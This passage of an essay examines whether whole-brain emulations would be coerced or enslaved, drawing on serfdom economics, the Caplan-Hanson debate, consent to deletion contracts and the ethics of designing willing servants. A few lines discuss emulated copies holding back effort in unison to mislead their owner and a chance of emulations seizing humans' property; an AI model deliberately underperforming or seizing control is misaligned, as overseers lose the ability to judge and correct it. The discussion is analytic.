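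Historians have drawn stronger conclusions, and *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) reviews their dispute. Michael Postan thought that labour scarcity had freed the serfs by giving them vacant farms and town workshops to go to. He also argued that lords had demanded more forced labour in the crowded England of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, when Domar's reasoning implies that they should have lost interest in it. Robert Brenner pointed out that the plague made labour scarce across Europe, yet serfdom declined in some countries and intensified in others. He attributed the difference to class struggle.

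Comparing countries can't settle this, because they differed in their laws and governments as well as in how much land they had. Klein and Ogilvie instead compared villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where landlords had similar legal powers over their serfs. A tax register of 1757 lists how many days of forced labour each village owed its landlord and how much land it had. Landlords supplied the figures, and state officials visited every village to check them. The average village owed about 27 days of human labour a week, and many villages also had to send draught animals.

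Land per household in a village could still have been related to something else that affected forced labour, such as the kind of work the landlord needed. To deal with this, Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021), in a later version of *Was Domar Right?*, matched 5,199 of the villages to a register of 1654. They used land per holding in that year, counting holdings that stood empty after the Thirty Years War, to predict land per household in 1757, and then tested whether forced labour varied with the predicted values. The method works if whatever else was distorting the comparison began to affect forced labour only after 1654.

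Klein and colleagues found that landlords did take more forced labour where there was more land per household. In villages with very little land, 10 per cent more land per household meant nearly 4 per cent more forced human labour. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful, and disappeared in the 5 per cent of villages with the most land per household. It was at least two and a half times as strong when they also counted the work of animals. They think this is because animals are harder to hide than people, so it is easier to check that they turn up. An emulation's owner could check even more easily that it is running, but this wouldn't show whether it is doing its best.

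There are two explanations for why the effect faded. *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2018) suggested that serfs in villages with a lot of land needed most of their time to stay alive, so lords couldn't take more without killing them. The 2021 version suggests that serfs with productive land of their own had more reason to shirk, which made forcing them more expensive. Neither limit would protect a captive emulation, which has no farm and doesn't have to grow its own food.

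The Bohemian study is good evidence that landlords who already had the right to force people to work used it more when labour was scarce. It can't show whether scarcity leads governments to grant that right. Among emulations, then, high wages would probably make slavery worse where the law allowed it or the police couldn't find it. There is much less reason to think that high wages would bring slavery to a society able and willing to prevent it.

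### Where could an emulation run to?

Domar and Postan could both be right about the effects of labour scarcity. In the model in *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011), scarcity gives employers one reason to use more coercion and another to use less.

In the model, an employer already has a worker in his power. He decides how much to spend on force and offers her a contract that pays her if the work succeeds and punishes her if it fails. She can accept it or run away. If she runs, she gets what she could earn elsewhere minus the harm he can do to her as she leaves. If she stays, she decides how hard to work, and working harder makes success more likely. Each extra unit of force lets him cut her pay for success by one unit. He saves that money only when she succeeds, so force is worth more to him when she works hard.

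When labour becomes scarce, output falls and the price of that output rises. The employer then wants more effort and uses more force to get it cheaply, as Domar would expect. But scarcity also raises the wages a runaway could earn. A worker with better alternatives costs more to motivate, so the employer settles for less effort and has less use for force. Scarcity therefore increases coercion only if it raises the price of output by more than it improves the worker's alternatives.

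This could explain why the same plague had opposite effects in different parts of Europe. Western serfs could run away to towns. In 1750, according to Klein and Ogilvie, 17 to 19 per cent of people in European societies without serfdom lived in towns of more than 5,000, compared with 7 per cent where it survived. But living near a town didn't always help serfs. Bohemian villages closer to towns owed as much forced labour as others, and sometimes more. Towns gave landlords somewhere to sell their goods, and townspeople used their legal privileges to keep serfs out of their trades.

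A runaway may also end up with another employer who uses force. If the chance of this is γ, then in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model

value of running away = free wage − γ/(1 − γ) × average level of coercion

If half of all runaways end up with another employer who uses force, the value of running away falls by the average level of coercion. If nine out of ten do, it falls by nine times that amount, because a worker who keeps running is likely to be caught repeatedly. Each employer who uses force therefore makes it easier for the others to keep their workers.

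An emulation would be in a far worse position than a serf, who could at least flee to a town at night. If its owner won't let its data leave, a rise in wages elsewhere makes its work more valuable without improving its alternatives, so only the effect Domar described remains. In the model, a worwho runs away also leaves her employer with nothing, so he has to offer her something to stay. An owner who has kept a snapshot loses very little when an emulation escapes, so he has hardly any reason to treat the next one better.

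The model also assumes that the employer can't dictate how hard the worker tries. If he could, the amount of force he used would no longer depend on the price of the output or on her alternatives. He would add force until another unit cost as much as the wages it saved. An owner who reran the same hour of work from a snapshot and compared the results might come close to dictating effort. Better pay elsewhere would then not reduce the force used on a captive emulation, even if it had some chance of escaping.

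Emulations that are legally free also need somewhere else to go. In *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor*, Conning and Kevane (2005) describe a hypothetical farming economy with two landlords and 80 peasant households. When the landlords compete for workers and tenants, each makes 19 units of income. If they agree not to deal with each other's peasants, and rent out land only to those who also work for them unpaid, each makes almost 33. Every peasant accepts, because the only alternative is to live off a tiny plot. The landlords can do this without capturing or owning anyone, as long as they don't poach each other's peasants. In Bohemia, the crown helped prevent poaching by making landlords send runaways back.

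Companies that host emulations could similarly agree not to accept each other's customers. An emulation with nowhere else to run would have to accept any terms that left it barely willing to go on, so its host would gain very little by owning it.

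## Whether forced emulations would work well

An owner who can stop an emulation from leaving still has to get good work out of it. In the condition q × w > c + m, q is a coerced emulation's output as a fraction of a free one's. Caplan and Hanson argued on their blogs in the summer of 2016 about how well coerced emulations would work. Caplan thought terror would make them excellent workers, and Hanson thought it would make them unfit for most jobs.

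### Caplan's five steps

Caplan predicted that a large majority of emulations would in effect be slaves, with little human personality. His argument goes like this:

1. Neither most humans nor their laws would treat emulations as human, because empathy evolved to help humans cooperate with each other and extends only weakly to anything else.
2. Humans would at first decide which brains to copy and what situation each copy wakes up in. Unless morals or laws stopped them, they would do whatever paid best, and slavery would be one of the options.
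3. Apart from morals and laws, employers have only one selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves, which is that they don't know how much each worker can do. They have even less reason to hold back if they can choose docile people.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. An owner could start a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and see what they achieve. The owner could then threaten all the other copies with horrible pain if they did any worse.
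5. Humans would stay in control. Treating emulations kindly would cost more and more as their economy grew, and docile emulations wouldn't organise a revolt.

Quotas are hard to set when owners don't know how much each slave can produce. As Caplan pointed out in his reply to Hanson, an owner who threatens to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine slaves out of ten. But a low quota lets the most able slaves produce less than they could. Caplan (2016) thinks this ignorance of ability is why owners treated artisans and city slaves better than field hands, and why some slaves could earn enough to buy their freedom.

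Hanson responds to the first two steps at Overcoming Bias by arguing that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect their copies to have decent lives or have to be killed against their will. He assumes they would be well-paid volunteers in a world that forbids slavery. That makes mass slavery an unlikely starting point, but the volunteers' expectations wouldn't bind whoever holds their scans ten years later. Hanson also concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

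The fifth step depends heavily on docility. Caplan calculated that if emulations live through millennia in one human year, and each generation has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing humans' property, the chance that they seize it in a given human year is about 40 per cent. He wasn't worried, because he expected emulations to be too docile to try.

### Hanson's four packages

Hanson read up on the economics of slavery to reply. His summary at Overcoming Bias divides rights over a worker into four packages. The first is full control, enforced by pain. The second is mixed control, which left slaves some discretion and income, and was more common in complex jobs and where slaves could easily escape or do damage. The third is debt, where the worker owes money but otherwise chooses a job and a home. Many slaves in southern US cities lived roughly like this, paying their owners a fixed sum plus a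 share of their earnings. The fourth is ransom, where the owner sells the rights back to the slave or the slave's associates, often on credit.

Hanson thinks full control would suit a few jobs in an emulation economy, but that debt would be good enough for most. We can use the earlier numbers to see when he would be right. Suppose a free emulation produces 100, running it costs 10 and coercing it costs another 5. An owner who turns a captive into a debtor, and collects everything it earns above its running cost, gets 90. Full control is more profitable only if q is above 1.05. But a debtor who keeps nothing has little reason to try. If it must keep 20 to stay motivated, the owner gets 70, and full control is more profitable if q is above 0.85. Someone who holds an emulation illegally can't offer it debt, because a debtor who can choose its own job could call the police.

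Hanson also argues from history that slaves were usually a minority even where they were common. He puts them at about 10 per cent of the population in the Roman Empire and the US South, and about 0.3 per cent of the world today. Historians can only estimate the Roman share, and the figure for the South is too low. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, gives shares from 25 per cent in Tennessee to 57 per cent in South Carolina. The modern figure is of the right order of magnitude. Acemoglu and Wolitzky cite an International Labour Organization count of more than 12.3 million forced labourers, a little under 0.2 per cent of the world's population in 2009.

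Even if the figures were correct, we could learn little from them about emulations, because the supply of slaves was limited, whereas an owner of emulations needs only one usable scan to copy. Hanson says that most slaves came from wars, and that slave populations usually shrank between wars because raising children took too long to pay off. Caplan agrees that enslaving most of the world would have taken many wars in which large populations suffered total defeat.

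Hanson offers two possible reasons why southern planters didn't turn their slaves into debtors. Credit markets may have failed, or full control may have been especially productive on plantations, which he finds more plausible. Hansen objects that the South had well-developed credit markets for buying slaves. This weakens the first explanation, although a bank that lent to planters might not have lent to slaves.

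### Effort and care

Fenoaltea (1984), in *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective*, offers a theory of why full control would be productive on plantations. It distinguishes work that mainly takes effort from work that mainly takes care. Pain and close supervision get more effort out of people, while ordinary rewards make them more careful. An overseer can easily see whether someone is digging, but not whether they have pruned a vine properly, and a resentful worker can ruin a vine in seconds. Threats also affect concentration. Fenoaltea notes that anger improves physical work but not mental work, and cites an estimate that no more than a quarter of soldiers under attack manage to fire their rifles.

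Fenoaltea estimates that an American slave in 1860 worked with about $200 worth of property that malice or neglect could damage, or a quarter of the price of an average slave. A Roman slave could tend vineyards that had cost about five times his own price to establish. Fenoaltea thinks this difference is why Roman plantations got less out of slave gangs than American ones did.

The same pattern appears in mining. Where free and forced miners worked together, the skilled men who cut the ore were free, and the forced workers carried and ground it. In the Colombian Chocó, where owners freed slave miners at high rates, the miners washed gold out of gravel, which takes more care than effort. Even the galley, one of Hanson's examples of full control, is a weaker example than it seems, because the best arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers.

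Slave owners who wanted careful work offered rewards. Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman owners often freed slaves, which gave those still enslaved a reason to cooperate. An emulation's owner would lose less by making the same offer, since they would keep the snapshot after freeing a copy. But the captive emulation would have to believe the offer, even though it sees only what its owner shows it.

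A slave has little reason to trust an owner's promise of a reward. This answers a reader of Caplan's post, who argued that slaves should be at least as productive as free workers because an owner can use every reward a free employer can, plus threats. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that employers who can use a lot of force have trouble committing to pay. In their model, workers also avoid learning skills that make them more useful to a coercive employer, because more productive workers face more coercion.

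Owners can also redesign work so that it is easier to force workers to do it. According to the National Humanities Center, planters who used gang labour split cultivation into simple tasks, which field hands did in lockstep under an overseer or driver who carried a whip. The owner of a thousand emulated lawyers might similarly split a case into small pieces and have other copies check each one. It is hard to guess how much of a lawyer's work could be split and checked this way.

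Caplan's best evidence that terror works for complex tasks is the Soviet atomic bomb. Stalin's top scientists feared execution and couldn't flee, and they succeeded quickly, which shows that people can do physics while frightened. But Soviet spies had given them the American design, and many of the scientists had their own reasons for wanting a Soviet bomb, so it's unclear how much fear contributed. Hanson points out that slaves in Stalin's Russia and Nazi Germany weren't known for their productivity. Caplan replies that the labour camps existed mainly to crush hated enemies.

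### When an employer gains by causing pain

In his book, Hanson takes the rarity of pain in advanced jobs today as a sign that it rarely works. Caplan replies that free workers would quit if an employer tried it. Chwe's model in *Why Were Workers Whipped?* (1990) supports Caplan, since it shows that threatening pain can be rational and that the people who suffer it are those with bad alternatives.

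Suppose an employer can see whether a job succeeds but not how hard the worker tried. Working hard costs her 10 and raises the chance of success from 50 to 90 per cent. She will do it only if success leaves her at least 25 better off than failure, because a 40-point increase in the chance of gaining 25 is worth 10. The employer can create this gap by paying her for success, hurting her for failure, or both. If the gap is exactly 25 and she accepts the job and works hard, her expected gain is the payment for success minus 12.5.

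| What she would get without the job | Payment for success | Pain for failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 25 | 0 |
| 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| −12.5 | 0 | 25 |

As a worker's alternatives get worse, the employer replaces pay with pain. Chwe uses the model to explain why employers in the industrial revolution beat child workers but not adults. A captive emulation would be in the bottom row or below it, because its owner can make refusal as unpleasant as he likes.

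The worker in the bottom row works hard but still gets hurt one time in ten, because some jobs fail anyway. If the employer could observe her effort directly, a gap of 10 would be enough, and he would never have to hurt someone who tried. Caplan's test copies are meant to provide that kind of information.

### Testing threats on copies

An owner could start thirty copies from one snapshot and give them all the same task, each with a different threat or reward. Since the copies would start out identical, differences in their output would come mostly from how the owner treated them. The owner could then restore the snapshot, try variations on whatever worked best, and use the most effective version on a million other copies, so the trial would cost almost nothing per worker.

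The owner could also measure q by having one copy work under threat and another work for good pay, believing it was free. Nobody has been able to compare a person with themselves in this way, though John Hare, another reader of Caplan's post, came close. He once employed a prisoner on work release who couldn't safely disagree with him, since even a baseless complaint would have sent the man back to prison. Hare found him less productive then than he was later as a free man. This is only one anecdote, and the man may have improved with practice.

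Copies could also mislead the owner by all holding back to the same degree. They could do this without communicating, because each can guess that the others will reason as it does. The owner would see thirty consistent results and underestimate what the copies could do. A copy that believed it was free would have less reason to hold back, so deceiving copies about their freedom would be useful for more than measuring q.

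The results would also go out of date. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's five steps, argued that owners would know what emulations can do only if the emulations' tasks stayed much the same for long periods of emulation time. A human who checked once a day would see an ordinary emulation's work once every three or four years of the emulation's time. McCluskey compares this to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. Top managers, who would run faster, might do millennia of work between checks. The owner would therefore need emulated overseers. These overseers might sympathise with the workers, unless the owner selected ones who didn't, as Caplan thinks plantations did.

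Another limit is that an owner can only reward or punish work they can score. A badly drafted contract may look fine until someone sues over it ten years later. Comparing drafts of the same contract from three copies would catch random slips but miss any mistake all three make, and would raise the running cost from 10 to 30. An owner could afford this when free workers earn 100, but not when they earn 20.

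Sabotage would be harder to plan for than on a plantation. Suppose each of 1,000 captives has a 1 per cent chance per year of finding a way to damage its work unnoticed. If they are all different people, the owner can expect about ten saboteurs a year and allow for the losses. If they are copies doing the same job, most years will have no saboteurs, but about once in a hundred years there could be a thousand. The average loss is the same, but the owner of the copies could lose the whole business at once.

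### Would owners choose docile people?

Caplan expects owners to copy docile people because it saves them the expense of torturing and frightening others into compliance. He says slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for the same reason. Hanson, in *My Caplan Turing Test*, replies that owners would make docility such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. He also thinks extreme docility is a bad fit for work that involves creativity, initiative or persuasion. Either frequent, expensive rebellions or this bad fit would put slaves at a disadvantage against free workers.

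Hanson also looked up docility in the five-factor model of personality (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism), which groups it with traits such as "submissive" and "dependent". According to his summary, these traits are linked most strongly to neuroticism, and also to higher agreeableness and lower openness. Neurotic people are less productive, and the effect of openness depends on the job, so only the agreeableness would help in most jobs.

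This is weaker evidence against Caplan than it looks, because it describes workers who are free to quit, and an anxious person who does badly in an office might respond more strongly to threats. Hanson found no data on whether docile slaves sold for more. But he reports that buyers in the South paid extra for a guarantee that a slave wouldn't run away, and paid less for slaves whose owners had chosen to sell than for those whose owners had to. Buyers presumably suspected that an owner with a choice was getting rid of someone sick or difficult.

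Correlations also describe averages, but an owner needs only one suitable person. Suppose there are a million candidates and docility is unrelated to productivity. The most productive of the million would be about 4.9 standard deviations above average. If the owner considers only the thousand most docile, the most productive of them would be about 3.2 above. If a standard deviation is 20 per cent of average output, an owner who insists on docility gets about 16 per cent less output than the best candidate would produce.

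Whether that is worth it depends on the wage. If docility saves the whole 5 spent on coercion, and both candidates would otherwise work equally well in captivity, the docile one is the better choice only if wages are below about 30. If docile people are less productive on average, as Hanson's summary suggests, the limit is lower. So Caplan may be right that some owners would choose docile people, but his claim that they would have little human personality doesn't follow, because someone who is content to serve can still have friends, tastes and a bad temper.

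### Pain without slavery

If fear of pain did raise output, employers might still use it after slavery was abolished. Suppose free emulations earn exactly their running cost of 10 for 10 units of work. Some of them voluntarily sign a contract that lets the employer hurt them whenever they slack off, and as a result they produce 12 units. They can now undercut everyone else, and as they copy themselves, pay falls until 12 units of work earn 10. Emulations that refuse the contract still produce 10 units, which now earn them about 8.3, so they can't cover their running cost.

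The standard example of workers choosing to be coerced is a story about Chinese boat pullers who supposedly hired a man to whip them so that nobody could slack while the others pulled. Nick Janusch, a reader commenting on *Amazon's Bargemen* (2014), believed that the economist Steven Cheung was the first to give the story an economic interpretation, in 1983, and said he had found no valid evidence that the whipping took place. The children who were beaten at work during the industrial revolution are a better precedent because their employers didn't own them, though the children hardly chose their contracts.

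Free emulations living at subsistence would already have a strong reason to work, because losing a job could mean losing their hardware. A threat of pain might add little. However, competition is likely to favour emulations that don't much mind deletion. Losing their hardware would frighten them less, so their employers would have more use for another threat, such as pain.

### How large q would have to be

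Hanson's argument about complex work might justify a q of 0.5 for a surgeon or a lawyer, but slavery would still be very profitable while wages are high. If free emulations can compete and wages are near the running cost, Caplan's claim that a large majority of emulations would be slaves requires coerced emulations to produce at least a third more than free ones in most jobs, assuming coercion still costs 5.

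A q above 1 seems possible for work that takes effort and is easy to score. Acemoglu and Wolitzky favour the view that farm output in the South collapsed after emancipation because freed people withdrew their labour, which suggests that q on the plantations was above 1. But the freed people chose rest or family over extra work, and the free emulations that survive competition may be those that would choose the work. Simple, repetitive tasks are also the ones ordinary software is most likely to take over. For work that takes care, q could be far below 1, or even negative if a hidden mistake costs more than the work is worth. For research and design, Caplan's case for a high q rests on the Soviet physicists.

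The comparison with free workers matters only if some emulations are free. If Caplan's first step is right and the law treats every emulation as property, employers will have no free emulations to hire. How well emulations work under threat would then affect only which of Hanson's packages an owner picks. For example, an owner might give an emulated surgeon interesting work and some money of her own, but no right to leave.

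## Servitude that begins with consent

An emulation could also lose the right to leave because its original gave up that right before being copied. The original would sign a contract that fixes the copy's work, starting wealth and the conditions under which its life ends, and the copy would wake up with the memory of signing it.

Hanson describes such a deal in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He was replying to Shulman, who thinks that groups whose members accept deletion would be unusually productive. Hanson thinks emulations could get most of the same gains from property rights, contracts and trade. They would agree in advance that a copy starts life with certain resources and that its life ends when it can no longer pay to keep running. He compares this to farming, where people have long faced starvation if they couldn't get enough food from their land. He accepts that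 people who took such terms calmly would have an advantage, but thinks this requires much less selection than devotion to a group would.

One argument that these terms respect choice is that an original knows what its copy will want far better than parents know what a child will want. A reader at Overcoming Bias argued that the original consents moments before the copy exists, whereas nobody asks children whether they want to be born. The same reader assumed that copies would own themselves and could end their lives painlessly at any time. Another reader objected that the original had agreed to make a copy, not to become one, and could be relaxing on a luxurious island while the copy did work that the original would never have accepted.

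How much the signature is worth therefore depends on who signs. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's book, one commenter pointed out that some egoists don't identify with their copies at all, so they would agree to be copied with few or no assurances about what happens to the copy. An employer who wanted to give as few assurances as possible would start with them.

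### The copy that objects on Monday evening

Suppose Nadia, an emulated accountant, agrees that a copy of herself will audit a company's books for eight hours and that the employer will then delete it. Nadia collects the fee and takes the day off. When the eight hours are up, the copy has finished the audit and says it doesn't want to die.

Hanson expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task, so the rule for Nadia's copy would apply to most of the population.

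The copy can't claim that it misunderstood the deal, because it remembers reading the contract and its values have hardly changed since breakfast. But at nine, before the copy was made, Nadia expected both a fee and a deletion. Now the copy faces the deletion while the original has the fee.

If the copy is the same person as Nadia, then it gave its own consent. But people can usually withdraw consent. A patient who signs a consent form in the morning can still refuse the operation that evening. To hold the copy to the contract, the employer must also argue that people can bind their later selves even when their lives are at stake.

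If the copy is a new person with Nadia's memories, nobody asked for its consent, and Nadia signed for somebody else, as parents once signed their children into apprenticeships. The employer could reply that the copy would not exist without the contract and that eight hours of life were better than none, but parents can't justify killing a child by saying that they would otherwise not have had it.

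On Parfit's view, how much of the copy will continue matters more than whether the copy is Nadia. Nadia still has everything the copy had at nine o'clock, so deletion destroys one day's memories, and the copy's fear of it is largely a mistake. On the same view, deletion is much worse after eight years than after eight hours, and the harm also depends on what happens to Nadia. If she was permanently erased at noon and left no snapshot, the copy is all that remains of her, and deleting it is about as bad as an ordinary death.

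One could also see the contract as a fair gamble. Before the copying, Nadia might have expected an even chance of waking up as either person. She would then have accepted the risk of a day's work and deletion in exchange for the chance of a paid day off, and the copy lost the gamble. This defence works only if Nadia really thought she might wake up as the copy, because otherwise she was gambling with what she believed was someone else's life.

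If nobody can tell which view of identity is right, there is a good reason to let the copy refuse. If the copy is a new person, enforcing the contract would kill someone who never agreed to it. Letting the copy refuse would at worst allow Nadia to break a contract, and money can make up for that.

### Can people sign away the right to refuse?

People sometimes bind themselves because they expect to change their minds. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* describes a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it even if he asks her to. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. Parfit thought she could reasonably feel bound by her promise to the young man, and feel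 that the older man couldn't release her from it.

This is a good case for letting an earlier self decide, but it differs from Nadia's. The Russian was protecting ideals he expected to lose, while Nadia's copy still has all of hers. He also stood to lose his land rather than his life.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery. The usual reason for respecting people's choices about their own lives is respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all future use of it, so that reason no longer supports the choice. Mill also cited Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that contracts for personal services should bind people only for a limited time.

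Mill's argument applies most directly to an emulation that promises, for itself and all its future copies, never to quit. It is harder to apply to Nadia, because her contract lasts only eight hours but covers the copy's whole separate life. If the copy is Nadia, she has given up one day and will be free on Tuesday. If it is someone else, Nadia has sold another person rather than herself, and the objection to that doesn't depend on Mill's argument.

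Letting copies back out would have a drawback. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* described someone who, before duplicating, arranges for one copy to suffer so that the other benefits. If the suffering copy can appeal to a law against abuse, the arrangement becomes impossible. Likewise, an employer who can't rely on the deletion may not offer Nadia's audit job. Anyone who thinks an eight-hour life is worth having will count that as a loss.

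Courts already treat broken employment contracts more mildly. They rarely force anyone to work, and usually make whoever broke the contract pay compensation. Under the same rule, Nadia's copy would live and Nadia would return the fee. That would give her a reason to think carefully, before signing such a deal, about whether her copies would go through with it.

### Who pays for the copy after five o'clock?

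Even if the contract can't bind the copy, someone has to pay for its hardware. A reader at Overcoming Bias argued that an emulation is a slave if the hardware's owner will delete it for not working. The reader contrasted this with a lazy man who starves, because he is killed by nature rather than by another agent. The reader allowed that the two cases might be alike if programs somehow had to work directly for their power or memory.

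One could reply that any tenant must pay for what he uses, and that a host that cuts off an emulation for not paying is only declining to support it for free. Hanson's farmers also faced death if their land didn't support them. Even then, nature may not be the only cause of a farmer's death, since he may be starving next to a full barn that the law prevents him from entering.

But an evicted tenant leaves alive and can look for another room. The equivalent for an emulation would be for the host to pause it, store its data and release them to anyone willing to run it. Storing an emulation costs little compared with running it, so a host that deletes the data has done more than stop paying to keep someone else alive. If the host keeps the data but won't release them, it is acting more like the emulation's owner than its landlord.

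The tenant argument also fails to justify deleting Nadia's copy at five o'clock, because her contract ends the copy's life whether or not it can pay. The copy could offer to keep working and pay rent like everyone else, but it would soon fall behind. If most workers are eight-hour copies, competition lowers the pay for a shift to roughly the cost of eight hours of hardware. A worker who rests for the other sixteen hours needs three times that. So if the copy starts with no money, deleting it when it can't pay, instead of at five, might extend its life by only a day or so.

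A small fund would help more. If running an emulation at human speed costs 10 a year, and cost is proportional to speed, the copy could retire at a thousandth of human speed for 0.01 a year. It would then have about nine hours of experience per calendar year. With interest at 5 per cent and running costs halving every two years, a fund of about 0.025 would pay for this indefinitely.

| Way to get eight hours of work | Approximate cost |
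|---|---|
| Copy deleted after its shift | 0.009 |
| Worker who rests for sixteen hours | 0.027 |
| Copy that retires at a thousandth of human speed | 0.034 |
| Copy that retires at a ten-thousandth of human speed | 0.012 |

A law that guaranteed the faster retirement would make short-lived copies more expensive than workers who rest, so employers would have little reason to make them. The slower retirement would keep short-lived copies cheap, but each retired copy would experience less than an hour per calendar year. A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* similarly suggested that copies who want independence from their families could wait, paused or running extremely slowly, until the economy had room for them.

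### Making minds that want to serve

Employers could avoid these disputes by using copies that never object. Competition already favours people who accept hard terms, and an employer who can edit minds could make copies accept them without waiting for competition to select such workers.

Bostrom discusses voluntary servitude in *Superintelligence* under the heading "Voluntary slavery, casual death". According to *Superintelligence 18*, he suggests that digital workers might live much like slaves without legally being slaves, and that selection might favour those who like it. He also imagines workers who would willingly return any surplus pay to their employers. One commenter called this fanciful, since workers on subsistence wages would have nothing to return. Another replied that people about to starve would agree to extensive changes to their minds if merely promised that they would not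 be left in abject pain. An emulation could thus consent first to copying, then to low pay and finally to an alteration that stops it from minding.

Willing workers wouldn't necessarily be happy. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from the same book, Bostrom (2014) says owners could adjust an emulation's mood with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery. They would presumably choose the most productive mood, which could be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom says we don't know which. He adds in a footnote that even if the workers were always pleased with their condition, the outcome might still be deeply objectionable on other grounds.

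In *Designing People to Serve*, Petersen defends creating willing servants. He accepts that an artificial person could matter morally as much as a human. But he says such a person might enjoy folding laundry as much as humans enjoy a fine meal, and he finds it hard to see what is wrong with creating someone like that and letting them do what they love.

Petersen defends making willing servants by imagining a machine that makes people to order. Using it to make an ordinary baby seems no worse than fertility treatment. Making a person who will love mathematics or dislike tobacco also seems acceptable, since parents try hard to raise children that way. He then supposes that natural selection eventually produces people who enjoy helping others more than anything else. Giving birth to one of them wouldn't be wrong, so he concludes that using the machine to make an exact duplicate wouldn't be wrong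 either. He extends the argument to servants with more specific desires, such as a robot nanny that longs to look after your children in particular. He answers the worry that such people wouldn't be free by arguing that everybody starts with desires they didn't choose, and that the servants could still reflect on theirs and resist them, as Gandhi resisted hunger.

Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, objects to creating willing servants, even ones who are happy, free to leave and never asked to do anything immoral. He thinks that creating them impairs their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern themselves. One reason is that a servant who wants whatever its master wants has no independent desires. Bales compares such a servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. His other reason is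 that someone gave the servant its desires because they were useful to others.

Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele to show why the origin of a desire matters. Ann is a hard-working graduate student. Beth works less hard until the dean hypnotises her into having a mind like Ann's. The two women now want much the same things, but it seems natural to say that only Ann governs herself.

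Bales and Petersen disagree mainly about whether a person's history can affect how free they are. Petersen's argument requires that two identical people are equally free however they came to exist. Bales assumes that history can make a difference, but admits that this is controversial and that he hasn't tried to settle it.

They disagree less about emulations, however. Petersen defends people who want to serve from the start, and he treats brainwashing someone who already has contrary desires as a different case. An emulation starts out with the desires of the human it came from. Editing Nadia's copy until it wanted only to audit would do to it what the dean did to Beth, and Petersen's argument would not justify that. An employer who instead copied someone like Ann, who already loved the work, would have a better defence. Even then, Bales might object that the copy exists only because Ann's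 desires suit the employer.

Chomanski argues in *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) that creating obedient artificial servants with human-level intelligence is unethical because it expresses something like the vice of manipulativeness on the makers' part. In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza worry especially about minds that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. They argue that people who design a mind with human moral standing should give it self-respect and the freedom to explore values other than those its makers would selfishly impose. An emulation of an ordinary person would probably have both already, so an employer who wanted a copy to accept deletion cheerfully might have to remove them.

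Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, take a position between Petersen and his critics. They don't think it is generally wrong to give artificial minds specific motives, but they say a mind capable of informed consent shouldn't have to work without it. They consider consent an unreliable safeguard if somebody has engineered it, or if one unusually compliant individual can copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also suggest letting earlier saved states of a mind inspect later changes and veto them. A version of Nadia saved last week, for example, could be run, see what the editor had done to her copy and have it undone. The veto would protect people from changes they would hate, but not from an employer who picked originals willing to approve anything.

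### Hanson and Hughes on what the law should do

Hanson and the bioethicist James Hughes argued at length about, among other things, whether governments should interfere with such bargains. Hughes had called Hanson's 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia" in his book *Citizen Cyborg* (2004). Hanson objected on a mailing list in 2006, and an edited transcript of the debate appeared as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007). Much of it concerns whether Hanson had been recommending this future or only predicting it. Hanson said he was predicting it, and that economists usually start with a lightly regulated case because it is simplest to analyse.

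Hanson and Hughes also disagreed about people who don't exist yet. Hanson leans towards counting their interests. He is glad that others created him and thinks that creating lives worth living is good, so a law that raises wages by keeping most emulations from existing also prevents a great deal of good. Hughes replied that only existing people have rights, so limits on copying don't wrong copies that are never made.

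Hughes wanted to redistribute from rich to poor, and Hanson asked him who the poor would be. Members of the most-copied families would each live on very little, so they would be the poor if copies were counted individually, but the same people would be the most successful emulations if copies were counted by family. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately because they would diverge quickly, though he thought nobody should be very confident about this. That view is hard to reconcile with his contracts made before copying. If a copy is separate enough to count as a poor person in its own right, it is harder to treat its original's signature as its own.

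Hughes admitted he would like to send a copy to work while he stayed home to read and cook. But he was troubled by David Brin's novel *Kiln People*, in which copies last only 48 hours but still agonise over whether they are separate people with a right to life. He wanted to introduce such copies cautiously. Brin, commenting on the debate, said he would consider rights for simulated people only after their work had met the real world's needs. This would leave emulations unprotected in the early years, when wages are highest and owners have the most to gain from forcing them to work.

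Hughes proposed laws that included a limit of 50 working hours a week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a requirement that emulations spend at least 30 per cent of their processing time on themselves. Hanson objected that the further regulation moves the economy from its unregulated state, the more people gain by evading the rules and the harsher enforcement must be.

Hughes pointed out that people evade existing laws too. He said he broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years. He proposed making enforcement better and cheaper, and then letting voters decide how much surveillance they want.

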